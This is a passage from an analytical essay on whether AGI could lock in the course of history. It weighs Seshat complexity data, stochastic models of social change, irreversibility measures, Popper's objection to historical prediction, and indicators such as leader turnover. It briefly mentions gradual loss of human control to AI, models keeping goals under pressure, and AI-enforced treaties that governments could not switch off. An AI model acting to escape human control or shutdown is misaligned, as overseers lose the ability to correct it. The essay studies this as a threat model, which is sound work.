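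All nine characteristics were correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.88, so a society that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. Turchin and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that captures the most variation between cases. This combination, called the first principal component, captured 77.2 per cent of the variation.

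They also tested whether the same pattern held in different parts of the world. They left out one region at a time and used the relationships between characteristics everywhere else to predict each characteristic in the missing region from the region's other eight. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Scores tended to be lowest for regions with few recorded societies.

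These results support the idea that large societies everywhere need similar things, such as officials and records, and they fit what happened on the separated continents. But they don't show that the effects of a society's starting point fade. A principal component describes how features vary together, whereas a mode, in the sense used for Markov chains, describes how fast a difference fades. Shuffling the dates of all 414 societies would not affect the first principal component, but it would destroy all the information about how quickly anything changed.

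In one hypothetical world, each region draws a level of complexity at random and keeps it forever. In another, each region draws a new level every century. If a region's population, writing and hierarchy always depend on its level in the same way, the first principal component could capture 77 per cent of the variation in both worlds, even though a region's starting level fixes its later levels in the first world and has no effect after a century in the second.

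The features that preserve most of the past may also lie outside the component. Seshat's measure of writing, for example, covers the kind of written records a society had but not their language. Two equally complex empires could have opposite values, and if AGI made one set permanent, that difference might matter more than everything the component measures.

### Fitting random processes to history

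Measuring how fast differences fade requires a model of change over time. *The Past as a Stochastic Process* (Wolpert, Price and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, proposes treating history as a stochastic process, one in which chance affects each step. It presents this approach as a way to find patterns in large historical datasets and compare cases, alongside traditional narrative history. According to a Santa Fe Institute press release, *New framework embraces uncertainty to make sense of history* (2024), David Wolpert thinks the approach could help distinguish random occurrences from truly transformative events. A search for branch points needs a similar distinction.

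Wolpert later helped to apply the idea. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, a paper first released in January 2026 and since revised, describe each society by a few numbers, x, which change according to

dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Here F(x) is the drift, the average direction and speed of change for a society in state x. D(x) sets the size of the random changes around that average, and dW is the random element. The researchers estimated F and D from the recorded paths of many societies at once.

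Their first application covers 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, each described by its level of democracy, inequality and income per person. At low and middle incomes, countries tended to move towards moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. At high incomes, they tended to settle at either high or low levels of democracy, and random changes were largest between those levels. When the researchers ran the model 1,000 times, starting from the position of the United States in 1992, the results for 2022 varied widely in both democracy and inequality.

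If the pattern at high incomes is real, it resembles the two-state world, and growing richer could make a country's political past matter for longer. But there are few rich autocracies, so this part of the model must depend on few countries. Thirty years is also too short to show how often rich countries would switch between the two states.

The second application uses Seshat data on 25 regions between 3800 BC and AD 1800. It measures each society's scale, including its population and territory, and its capacity to process information, called "computation". Regions tended to grow in both. A thousand runs starting from conditions in Latium, the region around Rome, in 700 BC followed the recorded direction on average, though individual runs differed a lot.

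In both applications, Bae and colleagues assumed that the same rules applied to every society throughout the period. This is a serious limitation here, because in the case where history becomes path-dependent with AI, the rules change. Only their third application, added in the revised version, lets the rules vary over time. It tracks how often 364 English words appeared in books each year from 1850 to 2019. Words associated with rationality became more common until about 1980 and then less common, while emotional words did the opposite. The estimated rules changed at about the same time. So the method can allow for a change of rules when it has yearly data on hundreds of cases, but the January version of the Seshat study had only about 250 observations in total.

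According to the January version, sparse data also tend to make the drift look too weak and the random changes too large. Underestimating the drift back towards normal would make the effects of shocks seem to last longer than they do. Overestimating the random changes would make societies seem to switch between stable conditions too often, so the effects would seem to fade too fast. We therefore can't say whether an estimated relaxation time is likely to be too long or too short.

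### Surprising events and one-way changes

Bae and colleagues calculate two further measures that seem relevant to branch points. The first is how surprising each change was under the model. A score of 2 means that a change at least as unusual had a one in 100 chance. The second is whether the society was still off its expected path at the next observation. Latium recovered after its unusual change around AD 600, during the Lombard expansion in Italy, whereas China's move towards higher inequality in 2010 seemed to persist.

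These scores are better for finding events worth studying than for identifying branch points. With 148 countries and 30 yearly changes each, chance should produce about 44 scores above 2. For countries, "persistent" means only that the change lasted until the following year. Bae and colleagues also acknowledge that the method misses departures that build up through many individually unremarkable steps. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control to AI in this gradual way.

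The other quantity is irreversibility, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recorded sequence of changes is than the same sequence in reverse. Its average was positive in all eight world regions in the study of modern countries, but it was close to zero for Latium over the long run.

Irreversibility measures how much a history differs from its reverse, not whether effects are permanent. A society might move around a circle of three forms of government, with a 90 per cent chance of going forward at each step and a 10 per cent chance of going back. Its history would look very different in reverse, because each forward step is nine times as probable as a backward one. Yet after 30 steps, less than 1 per cent of its starting point's influence would remain. A society that always keeps its first form of government has no irreversibility, because its history is the same in both directions,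 but the effect of its starting point is permanent.

### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we can't predict future discoveries, because predicting one would mean already knowing it. He also objected to treating a trend as a law. A population may grow for centuries, but only while certain conditions last, and the trend doesn't guarantee that they will.

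*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an example of this mistake. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams extended the rate at which coal production doubled into a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". The upward trend in Seshat's measure of complexity could mislead us in the same way if we took it for a law.

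Popper accepted that his argument leaves room for conditional predictions. We can predict what would follow if switching rates fell, even if we don't know which invention would lower them. We can also predict some limits, such as the minimum time for a message to cross the Milky Way, unless current physics turns out to be wrong. The argument also depends on knowledge continuing to grow in ways that matter. At technological maturity, it would no longer apply to technology, though people might still have new ideas about morality or art.

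In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Anders Sandberg said that Popper's criticism goes too far in places and that claims about the long-run future can in a sense be falsifiable. One way to make them falsifiable is to state the expected observations in advance. Someone who believes AI will cause lock-in could say now how much less often they expect regimes to fall by 2050, and what result would count against the belief.

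Another way around Popper's objection is to predict an outcome without predicting the discoveries that lead to it. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that we could be surer of the arrival of a technological singularity, a transformation driven by machine intelligence, than of the technical steps that would lead to it. This is a claim that history has an attractor, an outcome that nearly all paths lead to. Supporting it requires a reason to think the paths converge, and a past trend doesn't provide one.

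Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about history and technological change, not technical ones about AI. That seems partly right, since two people can agree about what a new model can do and still disagree about whether institutions will absorb it as they absorbed earlier technologies. But whether AI systems can keep a goal and whether regimes are lasting longer are empirical questions, and the answers should change views on both sides.

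### Signs to watch now

In Sober and Steel's example of strong evidence, a present state has a 96 per cent chance of occurring if the past was one way and a 2 per cent chance if it was the other. Observing that state favours the first possibility by 48 to 1. No observation available today provides nearly such strong evidence for one of the cases considered here over another.

A fall in how often leaders and institutions are replaced would point towards path-dependence from AI onward. Such a fall would be hard to detect at first. Suppose each of 190 countries has a 20 per cent chance of changing its leader in any year. We would then expect 190 changes in five years, and chance alone would produce a total at least 10 per cent lower about one time in fifteen. Better medicine or the end of term limits in a few countries could also cause a real fall. New leaders may also continue the old policies,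 so changes of leader are only a rough guide to whether values persist. The evidence would be stronger if regimes became harder to remove mainly where AI had replaced soldiers, police and officials. Even then, we would have to rule out the possibility that the most secure regimes had adopted AI first.

If AI systems got better at holding their goals under pressure, lock-in would be more feasible. The goal-drift experiments point weakly in this direction, since most newer models resisted direct pressure, though many continued the mistakes of a model that had already drifted. But we would expect companies to make AI more reliable in all four cases, because customers want it. A system that kept its goals for years while learning and replacing its own parts would be much stronger evidence. Repeated failure to build one, despite large investments, would point towards an ergodic or unpredictable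 future.

A change in the balance between attack and defence is less clear evidence. Easier defence would help preserve the present division of territory and power. Easier attack might make power change hands more often, as in an ergodic history, or it might let one attacker defeat everyone and then face no rivals. A gain for attackers is therefore evidence of lock-in only if one side alone has the advantage and keeps it.

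The stated duration of a new agreement matters less as evidence of lock-in than who would have to cooperate to end it. Rules meant to bind people for a very long time would point towards lock-in, and expiry dates would point away from it, but governments have long found permanence easy to promise. England and Scotland signed a Treaty of Perpetual Peace in 1502 and were at war by 1513. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, but any of them can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty enforced by AI systems that the signatory governments could no longer switch off would be much better evidence of lock-in than any wording.

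These signs could be stronger evidence together than separately if they were independent. Suppose all four appeared, and each was 1.5 times as likely if AI was making history path-dependent as if it was not. If the signs were independent, someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that AI was making history path-dependent should raise that to about 56 per cent. But a single cause, such as growing rivalry between great powers, could make governments hold on to power, build more reliable military AI, strengthen their defences and sign long alliances. If the signs all had the same cause and together were no more informative than one of them, the probability should rise only to about 27 per cent.
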